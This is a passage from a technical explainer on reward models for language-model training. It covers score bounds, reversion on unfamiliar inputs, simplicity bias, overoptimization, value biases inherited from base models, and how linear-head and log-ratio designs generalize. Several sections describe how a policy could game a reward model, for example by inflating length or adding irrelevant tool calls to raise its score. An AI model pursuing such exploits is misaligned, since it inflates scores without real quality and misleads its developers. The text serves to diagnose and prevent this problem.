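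A two-coordinate example shows how normalization bounds the score. With v = (1, 0), b = 0 and z = (t, 1), the score without normalization equals t, so it grows without limit as t increases. With normalization, the score equals √2 · t / √(t² + 1), which is 1.34 at t = 3, 1.407 at t = 10 and always below √2 (about 1.414). A policy also cannot increase any quantity in text without limit, since a response can become longer or contain more tool calls only until it fills the model's context window.

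The bound still allows large errors. If d = 4,096 and ‖v‖ = 1, a score can lie up to 64 above or below b, whereas the typical distance would be about 1 if u pointed in a random direction. A policy that found inputs for which u pointed in nearly the same direction as v could therefore raise the score far beyond its usual range. A difference of just 5 between two scores corresponds to a predicted preference of 99.3 percent. Training can also loosen the bound by making v longer. The bound applies to one reading of the hidden state, so if a developer adds up a separate score for each step of an agent's trajectory, the limit on the total grows with the number of steps.

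More recent theory covers networks that normalize somewhere other than just before the final layer. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained to convergence with squared loss. They proved that without layer normalization, some finite training set makes the average prediction over random initializations grow without limit. A single layer normalization anywhere in the network prevents this for every training set. They also fitted small ReLU networks to a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. Outside the data, the networks without normalization continued the local trend, while those with it soon levelled off, wherever the normalization was.

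Ziomek and colleagues note that their guarantee depends on gradient descent from random initial weights as well as on the architecture, because some normalized networks can reach the lowest training loss with weights that allow arbitrarily large predictions. The theorem therefore doesn't cover reward models, which start from pretrained weights and use a different loss. The bound ‖v‖√d needs no assumption about training, and a developer can compute it from the finished model's weights.

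### Reversion to a constant

A bounded score can still take any value within its bounds. One proposal is that unfamiliar inputs make the output drift towards the best guess available without looking at the input at all. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, call this guess the optimal constant solution and define it as the constant with the lowest average training loss:

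f* = the value of f that minimizes (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ)

For squared loss, f* is the mean of the training labels. For classification, it is the list of class frequencies.

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight data sets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews, using cross-entropy, squared loss or a Gaussian likelihood in which the network predicts a mean and a standard deviation. The test inputs differed from the training data in blur, noise, artistic style, or the group of patients or reviewers they came from. To measure the shift, they trained a simple classifier to tell the test inputs from the training inputs. The better this classifier did, the closer the main network's predictions generally came to the constant prediction with the lowest training loss.

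In Kang and colleagues' explanation, a trained network's weight matrices respond strongly to a few directions, and the representations of training inputs lie largely in those directions. Representations of unfamiliar inputs have smaller components there, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. The output then depends mainly on the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. The researchers calculated the output for a zero signal at a late layer and found that it was close to the best constant prediction, so training had in effect stored that prediction in the biases.

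In one of their experiments, a network took a CIFAR-10 image, which belongs to one of ten classes, and predicted the reward for naming each class or abstaining. Naming the right class earned 1, naming a wrong one earned −4, and abstaining earned 0. Each class is right for a tenth of the images, so naming it earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average. As the images became noisier, the predictions moved towards −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so a system that chose the option with the highest predicted reward abstained more often. Reverting to the average made the system more cautious here only because guessing had a low average reward in the training data.

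Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. On handwritten digits altered by an adversarial method, the signal grew instead of shrinking, and the predictions moved away from the constant. A network trained to estimate age from faces reverted toward the constant when the images were blurred, but not when impulse noise covered them with specks. It estimated higher ages as the noise increased, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. The evidence from text is also thin. For the Amazon reviews, the shifted test set contained only reviews that the model had misclassified, and a classifier's mistakes tend to be less confident than its correct answers even without a shift.

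Reversion can also occur in networks with normalization. Kang and colleagues found similar shrinkage in networks with layer normalization trained on digits and CIFAR-10. In the transformer described above, u cannot shrink because its length is always √d, but it can turn perpendicular to v. As it does, v · u approaches zero and the score approaches b.

### What reversion would mean for comparisons

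The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score differences, so no constant score is better than another. If every response gets the same score c, every difference is zero, the predicted probability is σ(0) = 0.5, and the loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.693 on every pair. Full reversion to a constant would therefore mean that the model scores responses equally and predicts no preference between them, but the loss does not determine what the shared score is. That score could also differ from prompt to prompt, because adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves their differences unchanged.

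Reversion is dangerous when it affects only some of the responses that a policy could produce. If every response had the same score, reinforcement learning would have no reward to increase, and the KL penalty would hold the policy at its starting point. Squared loss fits the final bias b to the labels, but under the Bradley-Terry loss b raises both scores in a pair equally. Its gradient is therefore exactly zero, and nothing ensures that unfamiliar responses get low scores. If their scores revert to 0 on a scale where human-written references average 0, as in Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries, an incoherent unfamiliar response would score as well as the average reference. Best-of-n would then choose it whenever all the familiar candidates scored below zero.

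Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested reward models in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 7B to predict 1 for a correct answer to a factual question and 0 for a wrong one, rather than training it on comparisons. They called a question unfamiliar if the base model did badly on it before fine-tuning. Half of the familiar training examples had correct answers. The unfamiliar examples all had correct answers in one version of the data and wrong answers in the other.

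As the test questions became less familiar, the scores moved towards 1 in the first version and towards 0 in the second, whether the answers were right or wrong. If the model had reverted to the overall average, the scores would have settled in between. Kang and colleagues conclude that a pretrained model learns a separate default guess for questions it cannot judge, based on the labels of the unfamiliar training examples. A small, difficult part of a reward model's training data may therefore determine how it later scores difficult inputs.

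The result does not show how a reward model trained on chat would score an agent trajectory, because the test questions had the same source and format as the training questions and differed only in subject matter. The experiment also did not test for reversion under the Bradley-Terry loss.

When a reward model cannot tell which of two responses is better, giving them equal scores may not minimize its expected loss. Suppose that annotators choose the longer response in 65 percent of the pairs that the base model cannot judge. Scoring the longer response ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62 higher gives an average loss of 0.647 on these pairs, compared with 0.693 for equal scores. Training would therefore teach the reward model to use length as a cue, since it can detect length even when the subject is obscure. This extrapolates from Kang and colleagues' hypothesis, but it suggests that an unfamiliar response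 could get a high score simply for being long.

### The simplest predictive feature

Networks can depend on an easy cue even when they have enough data to learn a better one. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's complexity as the smallest number of linear pieces in a decision boundary that makes the best possible use of that feature. A feature is simple if one cut-off separates the two classes, and more complex if the classes alternate along it.

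Shah and colleagues generated inputs with 50 coordinates, each of which predicted the label perfectly by itself. The first coordinate was simple because a single cut-off separated the classes. The other 49 were more complex because the classes alternated over five intervals, so separating them took four cut-offs. After training, the researchers shuffled coordinate values between examples. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced the networks to chance accuracy, while shuffling all 49 complex coordinates at once did not change the predicted classes and barely changed the scores. When the researchers removed the simple coordinate and retrained with the same amount of data, the networks learned the complex ones and reached 100 percent accuracy.

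In another experiment, each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4 percent accuracy on the photographs alone. In a further test, the simple feature predicted the label 95 percent of the time, while the complex ones predicted it perfectly. Small fully connected networks still used only the simple feature and reached about 95 percent accuracy on new data. Averaging several independently trained networks did not help, because they had all learned the same feature.

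These data sets make the contrast between features unusually sharp, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the pattern holds more widely. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) found support for a milder version on more natural images. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, models trained on Imagenette (a small subset of ImageNet) and on photographs of land birds and waterbirds depended on a low-dimensional projection of their inputs. An input can differ greatly from the training data in all other directions without changing such a model's output. In a reward model, the base model's representations would affect which cues are simple, so counting linear pieces in the raw text would be of little use for identifying them.

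Simplicity bias affects which feature the score depends on, while linear growth and normalization affect how far the score moves as that feature increases, so the patterns can occur together. For example, a reward model might score trajectories by how thorough they appear, with the score rising steadily over the first twenty tool calls and then levelling off. Wang and colleagues observed that evaluators favour agents with unnecessary tool calls, which would fit this description, although they did not trace the bias to its cause.

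### A theory of learned features and optimized policies

The analysis by Higuchi and colleagues of a network that learns the hidden direction behind the true reward also covers what a policy gains from the result. Let u be the component of the Gaussian input along that direction. Once enough neurons have aligned with the direction, the first layer stays fixed and a weighted regression on noisy reward labels fits the output layer. The finished reward r then defines a policy that tilts the original distribution towards high scores:

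π(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

This is the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, and a smaller β means stronger optimization.

Their theorem limits how much true reward this policy loses compared with a target policy. Part of the loss comes from using a different β from the target's, and part from errors in the learned reward. If the true reward falls off quadratically around its maximum and the regression weights each example by exp(label/β), the bound on the second part is proportional to

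D · [β^(−1.75) · (1/N + ε) + β^(−1.375) · (Tδ)^(−1/4)]

Here N is the number of neurons, ε is how far the aligned neurons still are from the hidden direction, and T is the number of examples in the regression. The result holds with probability at least 1 − 4δ. The factor D is large if the weighted training distribution poorly covers the policies between the ideal one and the learned one.

With D held fixed, halving β multiplies the term with N and ε by 3.4 and the term with T by 2.6. Canceling the increase in the T term takes about 45 times as many examples, since 2.6⁴ ≈ 45. These are upper bounds, so the actual loss could be much smaller. D also depends on β, so the calculation leaves out part of the increase. In a more realistic version, the weights come from an imperfect earlier reward model instead of the labels. The bound then has an extra factor, which grows as that model concentrates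 the weight on a narrow region of high scores. Higuchi and colleagues identify this as a statistical mechanism behind overoptimization, in which a higher reward-model score goes with lower true quality.

The theorem requires the true reward to be a polynomial in u with an upper limit, such as 1 − (u − 2)². Higuchi and colleagues assume this to exclude extreme inputs with infinitely high rewards. The Gaussian density falls like exp(−u²/2), so a reward of u³, which has no upper limit, would make the tilted density proportional to exp(u³/β − u²/2). This grows without limit as u increases, so it cannot be a probability density.

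The learned reward can have the same problem even if the true one does not. The network's units have an upper limit too, but a unit with a negative output weight adds a term with no upper limit. The theorem therefore applies to policies restricted to a fixed radius in the directions that affect the reward. It describes what is lost by optimizing an imperfect reward within that region and does not cover how the score behaves beyond it. A transformer with a normalized final state needs no such restriction for the tilted policy to exist, because exp(r/β) cannot exceed a fixed value.

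### Choosing a prediction for a given model

For a normalized transformer, a reasonable starting assumption is that if unfamiliar responses contain a simple cue, the score follows it and then levels off, and that otherwise the scores gradually stop favouring one response over another. Most of the evidence comes from models that score neither text nor preferences, so the developer should test this assumption on the reward model itself.

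The first check needs no new data. If the model normalizes its last hidden state and computes the score from it with one linear layer, the developer can compute the limit on the score, ‖v‖√d, and compare it with the spread of scores on held-out responses. If the limit is close to that spread, the score has little room to grow, but if the limit is many times larger, the score could still behave as if it were unbounded over the range that a policy can reach.

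The remaining checks use inputs that move step by step away from the training data. To test a chat-trained reward model that will score agents, the developer could take a successful and a failed trajectory for the same task and add 10, 20, 30 and 40 irrelevant tool calls to each. Subtracting the score of one fixed response to the same prompt from each score removes the arbitrary constant C(x). The predictions differ as follows.

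| Probe | Linear growth | Reversion to a constant | Simplest feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add irrelevant tool calls in equal steps | Each step changes the score by a similar amount | The changes die out | The score follows the number of calls or the length, perhaps up to a plateau |
| Compare success with failure at the same number of calls | The gap stays the same or changes steadily | The gap shrinks towards zero | The gap is small from the start |
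| Score several unrelated kinds of strange response to one prompt | The scores spread apart | The scores converge on one value | The order depends on how much of the cue each response contains |

Reversion and normalization both make a reward curve level off, but comparing unrelated responses helps to tell them apart. Under reversion, repeated tool calls, garbled text and an answer in an unexpected format should all approach the same score, whereas saturation from normalization can leave each at a different level. If the scores converge, the developer can compare the common value with the scores of ordinary responses to see whether strange responses have an advantage in best-of-n.

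A small gap between the scores of successful and failed responses may also mean that the base model cannot tell them apart. Shah and colleagues' shuffling test can help identify the cause. The developer replaces the content of each response with material from another task, keeping its length, format and number of tool calls. If the scores hardly change, they depend on those surface properties. The developer can then retrain the model on pairs matched for the suspected cue, as Shah and colleagues did by removing the simple coordinate, to see whether it could have learned the difference.

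The probes should include responses found by search as well as ones written by hand. The developer can sample several hundred trajectories from the policy, keep the highest-scoring few and run the same comparisons on them. In the image experiments, reversion held for most kinds of corruption but failed for adversarially constructed inputs. Training a policy is a similar search for high scores, so a reward model that gives random nonsense a safely low score may still give a very high score to the strange responses that optimization finds.

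## Finding what the base model contributed

To find out what the base model contributed to a reward model's scores, a developer can train two reward models on the same comparisons, starting from different base models, and look for systematic differences between their scores. Probing only one reward model shows how it scores unfamiliar responses, but not which part of that behaviour came from the base model. Questions about values suit this test well because few annotators ever have to choose between "freedom" and "love", yet a reward model will score both.

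### Scoring every one-word answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called exhaustive token search. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3 models have about 128,000 tokens, and Google's Gemma 2 models have about 256,000. The researchers gave each token in turn as the whole response to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and sorted the tokens by the reward model's score. Because the search covers every one-token response, it always finds the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

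They applied it to ten open reward models from the leaderboard of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Six were built on Llama 3 models and four on Gemma 2 models. Two from the same developer gave noticeably different results. The Gemma-based one ranked variants of "love" near the top, along with "wonder" and "hope". The Llama-based one ranked "freedom" above "love" and also ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. At the bottom, the Gemma-based model had mostly slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model had mostly fragments of code.

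Raw scores from different reward models are not comparable, since the average token scored about −30 in one model and 17 in another. Christian and colleagues therefore compared rankings. For each of the 45 pairs of models, they calculated Kendall's τ, the share of token pairs that both models put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The choice of base model alone accounted for 27 percent of the variance in these differences between rankings, according to the team's follow-up paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026).

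The 27 percent does not isolate the base model's effect. When the 2025 paper included base model, developer, size and leaderboard rank in one regression, rank had nearly all the explanatory power. The best-fitting regression had a coefficient of 0.69 for rank and 0.05 for base model. These factors are hard to separate in this sample because three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and ranked in the top five, while every Llama-based model had 8 billion or fewer and ranked between 10 and 20. Controlling for rank may also remove some of the real effect, because a better base model probably produces a better reward model.

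The 2025 paper also found that common English words tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers adjusted for how positive or negative each word was, the pattern remained significant in five of the ten models for the "greatest thing" prompt and in eight for a "worst thing" prompt. Christian and colleagues suggest that word frequencies from pretraining influence the reward.

### Agency and communion in ten public models

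The 2026 study replaced individual words with two word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. The Big Two dictionary covers agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "skills", "capability"), and communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "friends", "relationships"). The second edition of the Moral Foundations Dictionary covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. Christian and colleagues used the same ten reward models to score 263 Big Two words and 2,040 Moral Foundations words as answers to 54 prompts. Half the prompts asked for the best thing and half for the worst, and they varied in the adjective, the scope ("ever", "of all time", "in the world") and the request for a one-word answer.

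When ranking words for "the best thing", Llama-based models placed agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models placed communion words higher. The averages differed by about four tenths of a standard deviation (Cohen's d between 0.40 and 0.43). If the two distributions are bell curves of equal width, a random draw from the higher one exceeds a random draw from the lower one about 61 percent of the time.

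On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included more communion words than agency words in both a Gemma-based model and a Llama-based model, but the gap was larger in the Gemma-based one. Its top ten included five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based model's included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

The negative prompts test whether Llama-based models simply give agency words high scores whatever the question. Under prompts asking for "the worst thing", the pattern reversed, as it should if the scores reflect something like a value. The results for the moral foundations were mixed. Care reversed, but the differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity had the same direction under both kinds of prompt, so those word lists may partly measure how a model scores certain words regardless of the question.

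### Tracing the difference to the base models

If the difference comes from the base models, it should already be present in the probabilities they assign to words. Christian and colleagues took the 82 nouns from the Big Two list that are single tokens in both vocabularies and ranked them by their log probability as answers. Agency nouns ranked higher in Llama 3.2 3B and communion nouns ranked higher in Gemma 2 2B, and the pattern again reversed for negative prompts. The same pattern appeared in both the instruction-tuned versions, from which developers usually build reward models, and the purely pretrained versions. The difference therefore predates both instruction tuning and reward modeling.

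The researchers then expressed the difference between the two language models as a reward. As before, the policy π that solves the KL-penalized objective is proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β). Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Like C(x), it depends only on the prompt and does not affect the ranking of responses. The formula works for any two language models that give some probability to the same responses. With Gemma as π₀ and Llama as π, the log ratio is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. Nobody trains this reward, unlike the log-ratio reward models that Razin et al. (2026) examine in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*

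In practice, the plain log ratio gives its most extreme values to tokens that neither model would ever produce. Suppose that Gemma gives a fragment of code a probability of 10⁻¹² and Llama gives it 10⁻⁸. The log ratio is 9.2. If "Freedom" goes from 0.05 to 0.5, a change that anyone would notice, the log ratio is only 2.3. Christian and colleagues therefore weight the ratio by the average of the two probabilities, p for the first model and q for the second:

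MWLR = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

This mixture-weighted log-ratio is 0.63 for "Freedom" in the example and less than 0.0000001 for the fragment of code. Swapping the two models changes only its sign. The weighted log-ratio ranks tokens by how much they contribute to a visible difference in behaviour, but unlike the unweighted log-ratio, it is not the exact reward that would turn one model into the other.

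To test the measure, the team fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer such prompts with ten words, including "obedience", "tradition" and "duty", and then compared the altered model with the original. On held-out prompts in the chat format used for fine-tuning, those ten words had the ten highest values. One of the alternatives, which weights by the second model's probability alone, did equally well, but the team chose the mixture because it treats the two models symmetrically. The test involved a large, deliberate change, so it provides little evidence of how well the measure detects slight ones.

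In a comparison of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest value among the 85,517 tokens the models share. "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark for bold text. "Friend" was an exception to the split, ranking sixth on Llama's side. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of the two families' instruction-tuned models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size. Because these pairings reuse the same ten models, they provide much less evidence than 21 independent comparisons would.

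The two rankings agree, but it is still unclear how the difference gets from the probabilities into the reward. A reward model replaces the layer that produces word probabilities with a new one. The base model's probability for "Love" also comes from its hidden state before the word, whereas the reward comes from the hidden state after it. Christian and colleagues leave the mechanism to future work.

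### Same comparisons, different base model

The ten public models differ in size, data and training method as well as base model. To isolate the base model's effect, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They used the Bradley-Terry loss and identical settings for both. They trained with low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. Each run made two passes through the data in batches of 16 preference pairs. The pairs came from either Skywork v0.2, which has about 77,000, or subsets of Unified Feedback, which has about 850,000.

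In the Skywork runs, the researchers saved each model every 1,000 steps and repeated the token search on each checkpoint. Throughout training, the Llama-based model ranked agency words higher and the Gemma-based model ranked communion words higher. The gap was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed over the first four, and then stabilized. Both models moved towards each other. The Gemma-based model raised "choice" and lowered "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised "families" and "marriages" and lowered "accuracy" and "decision".

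By the first checkpoint, at step 1,000, each model had seen 16,000 pairs. The output layer starts out random, so the gap must have formed during those steps. This fits the earlier two-weight example, in which the scale of a feature determined how much that feature contributed to the score. The comparisons may have taught both models to reward something like a warm or helpful answer, and each base model may have determined which words were closest to it.

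The team then varied the amount of data, training on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback. More pairs reduced the final gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models, and the source of the pairs made little difference. It took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the gap.

In two further comparisons, the differences persisted despite more training. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its distance from the other two did not shrink during the Skywork run and remained after about 100,000 pairs of Unified Feedback. The team also found a striking gap between Gemma-based and Llama-based models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. These models belong to the Generalizable Reward Models series, whose training keeps the base model's language layer and adds a regularizer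 to preserve its ability to generate text. This may preserve the base model's biases too. The original "love" and "freedom" models came from the same series, so the best-known example of inherited values may also be an unusually strong one.

### Whether more comparisons remove the bias

A prior that data can overcome and a bias that persists should leave different traces as the data grow. Suppose that each base model supplies a Gaussian prior with mean m for some value, and that this prior carries as much weight as k comparisons. After N comparisons that point to d on average, the Bayesian estimate is

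(k · m + N · d) / (k + N)

Two base models with different m but the same k then differ by

gap(N) = gap(0) · k / (k + N)

If k is 20,000, then 61 percent of the original gap remains after 13,000 comparisons, 16 percent after 106,000 and 3 percent after 632,000. If the comparisons do not affect 30 percent of the gap, the remaining shares are instead 72, 41 and 32 percent, and more comparisons of the same kind cannot bring them below 30 percent.

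The Unified Feedback runs resemble the first curve, at least for Gemma and Llama. The plateau in the Skywork run and the results for Qwen look more like the second. Both patterns can occur because preference data bear on some aspects of a value and not on others. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) supports this reading. The study trained linear reward layers on 10,000 pairs from each of four data sets and tested them on the same held-out comparisons. Accuracy depended both on how well the training pairs covered the test comparisons and on how large the reward differences were, and neither was enough alone. A few thousand pairs that address a question about values might therefore do more to settle it than a hundred thousand more about code and cooking.

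Independent evidence comes from language models trained on preferences. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) combined two base models, two feedback data sets and two training methods. At intervals during training, they asked each model what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake, and estimated how it weighed informing the listener against being kind. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. The choice of data set shifted the models but did not make the two base models converge, and Qwen put more weight on informing the listener than Llama under every combination of data set and training method. One exception to this lack of convergence was the balance that a speaker appears to want to project, which under reinforcement learning ended near the same value in all four combinations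 of base model and data.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested whether further training could remove a model's political leaning. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on survey answers from Democrats and Republicans, mixed in different proportions, to produce eleven models ranging from one political extreme to the other. A second round of fine-tuning on a balanced mixture of example answers removed the leaning from all eleven. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, left them close to where they started when the mixture was balanced. With DPO, the most extreme models needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become neutral.

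That result should not carry over unchanged to reward models, because the two losses have different neutral points. DPO puts β · log(π/π₀) in the place of the reward, where π₀ is normally the model at the start of this training. If half of the pairs favour answer A and half favour B, the loss is lowest when A and B have equal rewards, and so when

π(A | x) / π(B | x) = π₀(A | x) / π₀(B | x)

Under DPO, balanced comparisons thus train the model to keep its original odds. An ordinary reward model has no π₀ in its loss, so the same pairs push it towards r(x, A) = r(x, B), whatever its base model favoured. An inherited bias in a reward model ought therefore to be removable for responses that the comparisons cover, and Liu and colleagues' DPO result would overstate how well it persists there. But nothing in the loss pushes together the scores of responses outside the comparisons.

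If the policy and the reward model share a base model, a remaining bias can count twice. Suppose the starting policy favours "Love" over "Freedom" by 4 to 1 and the reward model scores "Love" one point higher. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 1, optimization multiplies the odds by e, to about 11 to 1. A stronger KL penalty would reduce the reward model's contribution but keep the policy closer to its starting odds of 4 to 1.

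### Testing a developer's own base model

Llama 3 and Gemma 2 date from 2024, so developers can't use these studies to look up the biases of newer models. The controlled experiment is simple enough to repeat on those models.

1. Choose two or more base models of similar size and train a reward model from each on the same pairs, in the same order and with the same settings. Repeat at least one run with a different random seed to see how much the scores vary by chance. (Two copies of a base model pretrained from different seeds would isolate a narrower source of variation.)
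2. Write probes that contrast two values the preference pairs rarely contrast, each with a positive and a negative version of the prompt. For a reward model that will score agents, the contrast might be between trajectories that stop to consult the user and trajectories that finish the task alone.
3. Rank the responses within each prompt, and take the difference between the two groups' median ranks.
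4. Train on nested subsets of the data, doubling the size each time, and plot the gap between base models against the number of pairs.

The negative prompts allow a correction in the third step. Suppose the gap between two base models is 3,000 ranks for positive prompts and −1,000 for negative ones. Half the difference between these gaps, 2,000, is the part that changes sign between positive and negative prompts, and it can count as a difference in values. Half their sum, 1,000, is the same for both kinds of prompt and probably reflects the words themselves.

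In the fourth step, comparing finished models is safer than comparing checkpoints from one run, because a learning rate that decays towards zero will flatten any curve. If the gap keeps shrinking as the data double, more of the same data may be enough. If it levels off well above the variation between seeds, the developer needs preference comparisons that address the value in question, or a different base model. Comparing the base models' log probabilities on the probes beforehand takes almost no compute and shows where to look for a gap.

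One-word answers are convenient to study, but most reward models score much longer ones. In 2025, Christian and colleagues used a gradient-based search to find high-scoring answers of several tokens, which were mostly ungrammatical but had similar themes. However, they ran the two- and three-token searches on only one Gemma-based model, so those searches can't confirm a difference between base models. The controlled runs used models of 2 and 3 billion parameters, low-rank adaptation throughout, fixed seeds and one main pair of values. Larger models might need more or fewer than 100,000 preference pairs, though the log-probability gap grows with model size, which is some reason to expect more. Longer probes can come from opinion questions, such as those on controversial topics that Elle uses in *Reward Model Perspectives* to compare reward models with demographic groups.

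The procedure also cannot detect a bias that all the base models share. If two models favour long answers equally, the gap between them is zero. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found continuing problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence in five high-quality reward models. Detecting shared biases therefore requires some comparison with people. The 2025 study used data from a website where more than 12,000 visitors had compared things, people and ideas from Wikipedia. On average, a reward model's ranking had a correlation of 0.29 with the visitors' ranking and 0.55 with another reward model's. The visitors were not a representative sample and saw pictures that the models did not, but the results show that reward models can agree with one another considerably better than with people.

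## Choosing how the score is computed

After choosing a base model and collecting preference pairs, a developer still has to decide how the network will turn a response into a score. Three designs can share the same base model and pairs, but they generalize differently to unfamiliar responses.

A linear head, the design that Stiennon and colleagues used, multiplies the hidden state h(x, y) at the end of the response by a vector of learned weights u:

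r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

A log-ratio model has no extra layer. Its score measures how much training has changed the probability of the response:

r(x, y) = β · ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

DPO uses this expression in place of the reward, so any language model trained with DPO can also serve as a reward model.

A generative judge receives the response as part of a question and outputs its answer as text. In a simple version, the question ends with "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and the score is the probability of "Yes" as the next token. Other judges compare two responses and output "A" or "B", and some generate their reasoning first.

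Razin et al. call linear heads explicit reward models and log-ratio models implicit ones. "Implicit" here means that the reward is computed from a language model's probabilities. This usage is unrelated to the implicit prior, which all three designs have.

The formulas alone put different limits on the score far from the training data. The output of a linear head on a normalized hidden state has a fixed bound, and the probability of "Yes" stays between 0 and 1. A log-ratio sums one term per token, so its possible range grows with the length of the response.

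### How one comparison changes other scores

Several earlier studies found that log-ratio models rank unseen responses less accurately than linear heads. To find out why, Razin et al. calculated how one training step on a pair (y⁺, y⁻) changes the score of another response. They held the hidden states fixed, so only the last layer was trained.

For a linear head, the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to u is −g · (h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)), where g = σ(r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺)) is the probability that the model gives to the wrong order. With learning rate η, the step changes the score of a response y′ to a prompt x′ by

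Δr(x′, y′) = η · g · h(x′, y′) · (h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻))

The words of the responses affect the step only through their hidden states. Suppose annotators prefer "yes", with hidden state (1, 0.2), to "no", with hidden state (−1, 0.1). The difference is (2, 0.1). If "certainly" has the hidden state (0.9, 0.3) and "never" has (−0.8, 0.2), the step raises the score of "certainly" by 1.83ηg and lowers the score of "never" by 1.58ηg. Neither word appeared in training, but their scores change because the base model had already placed them near "yes" and "no".

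A log-ratio model computes its probabilities from a matrix with one row U_v for each token v in the vocabulary. For a one-token response,

ln π(y | x) = U_y · h(x) − ln Σ_v exp(U_v · h(x))

The hidden state h(x) depends only on the prompt, because the model predicts the response before reading it. The sum over the vocabulary is the same for both responses and cancels in their score difference. The training step therefore adds ηgβ · h(x) to the row for "yes", subtracts the same vector from the row for "no", and leaves every other row unchanged. The score difference between "certainly" and "never" depends only on their two rows, so it stays at zero.

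In longer responses, every token a of the new response interacts with every token b of the training responses. The preferred response contributes a sum over all these pairs of tokens. Each term is the dot product of the hidden states just before a and b, times a coefficient:

ρ = [1 if a = b, otherwise 0] − π(a | context of b) − π(b | context of a) + Σ_v π(v | context of a) · π(v | context of b)

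The rejected response contributes a similar sum with the opposite sign. Suppose a and b have the same context, in which the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "certainly" 0.3 and one other token 0.2. The last term is then 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. If the preferred response contains "yes", the coefficient is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.38 = 0.38 for another "yes" and −0.3 − 0.5 + 0.38 = −0.42 for "certainly". Because probabilities add up to one, raising the probability of one word takes probability away from its synonyms, so a log-ratio model can lower the score of an answer that means the same as a preferred one.

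### Responses made of unseen tokens

Razin et al. turn the one-token calculation into a theorem. It assumes fixed hidden states, one-token training responses, training pairs that both designs can fit perfectly and a small enough learning rate. Under these assumptions, gradient descent brings both designs to perfect accuracy on the training pairs. But when the log-ratio model compares two one-token responses that never appeared in training, it always gives a tie, which counts as 50 percent accuracy, no matter how good the hidden states are.

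The linear head eventually ranks correctly every unseen pair that the maximum-margin weights rank correctly. These weights are the shortest vector u that separates the two responses in each training pair by at least 1. The usefulness of this guarantee depends on the base model's representations. If the base model places "certainly" near "no", the linear head will probably rank "certainly" incorrectly.

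To test the prediction when all weights are trained, Razin et al. wrote four answers that express agreement and four that express disagreement. They trained reward models from four small base models to prefer agreement with 80 statements. The linear-head and log-ratio models both ranked the original answers perfectly. On reworded answers, the linear-head models still reached 100 percent accuracy, while the log-ratio models reached about 2 percent.

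The log-ratio models did much worse than the 50 percent in the theorem, and a shared word may be part of the reason. Two of the four rejected answers began with "My judgement", and both of the reworded agreeing answers began with "My response". A model trained to make "My" less likely as a first word would give lower scores to the correct answers. Shared tokens would still be the cause of this failure, but it would not mean that log-ratio models usually reverse the order of paraphrases.

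### New wording and new subjects

In their main experiments, Razin et al. trained each design on 2,000 ordinary preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a chat data set. They used six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and three random seeds for each. They tested on 200 held-out pairs, on the same pairs after GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated the responses, and on two sets of math problems and one of code. They then repeated the experiment with 1,000 training pairs from RewardMATH, a set of math solutions.

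The table gives the average accuracies in percent. The judge in these experiments used the probability of "Yes" and wrote no reasoning.

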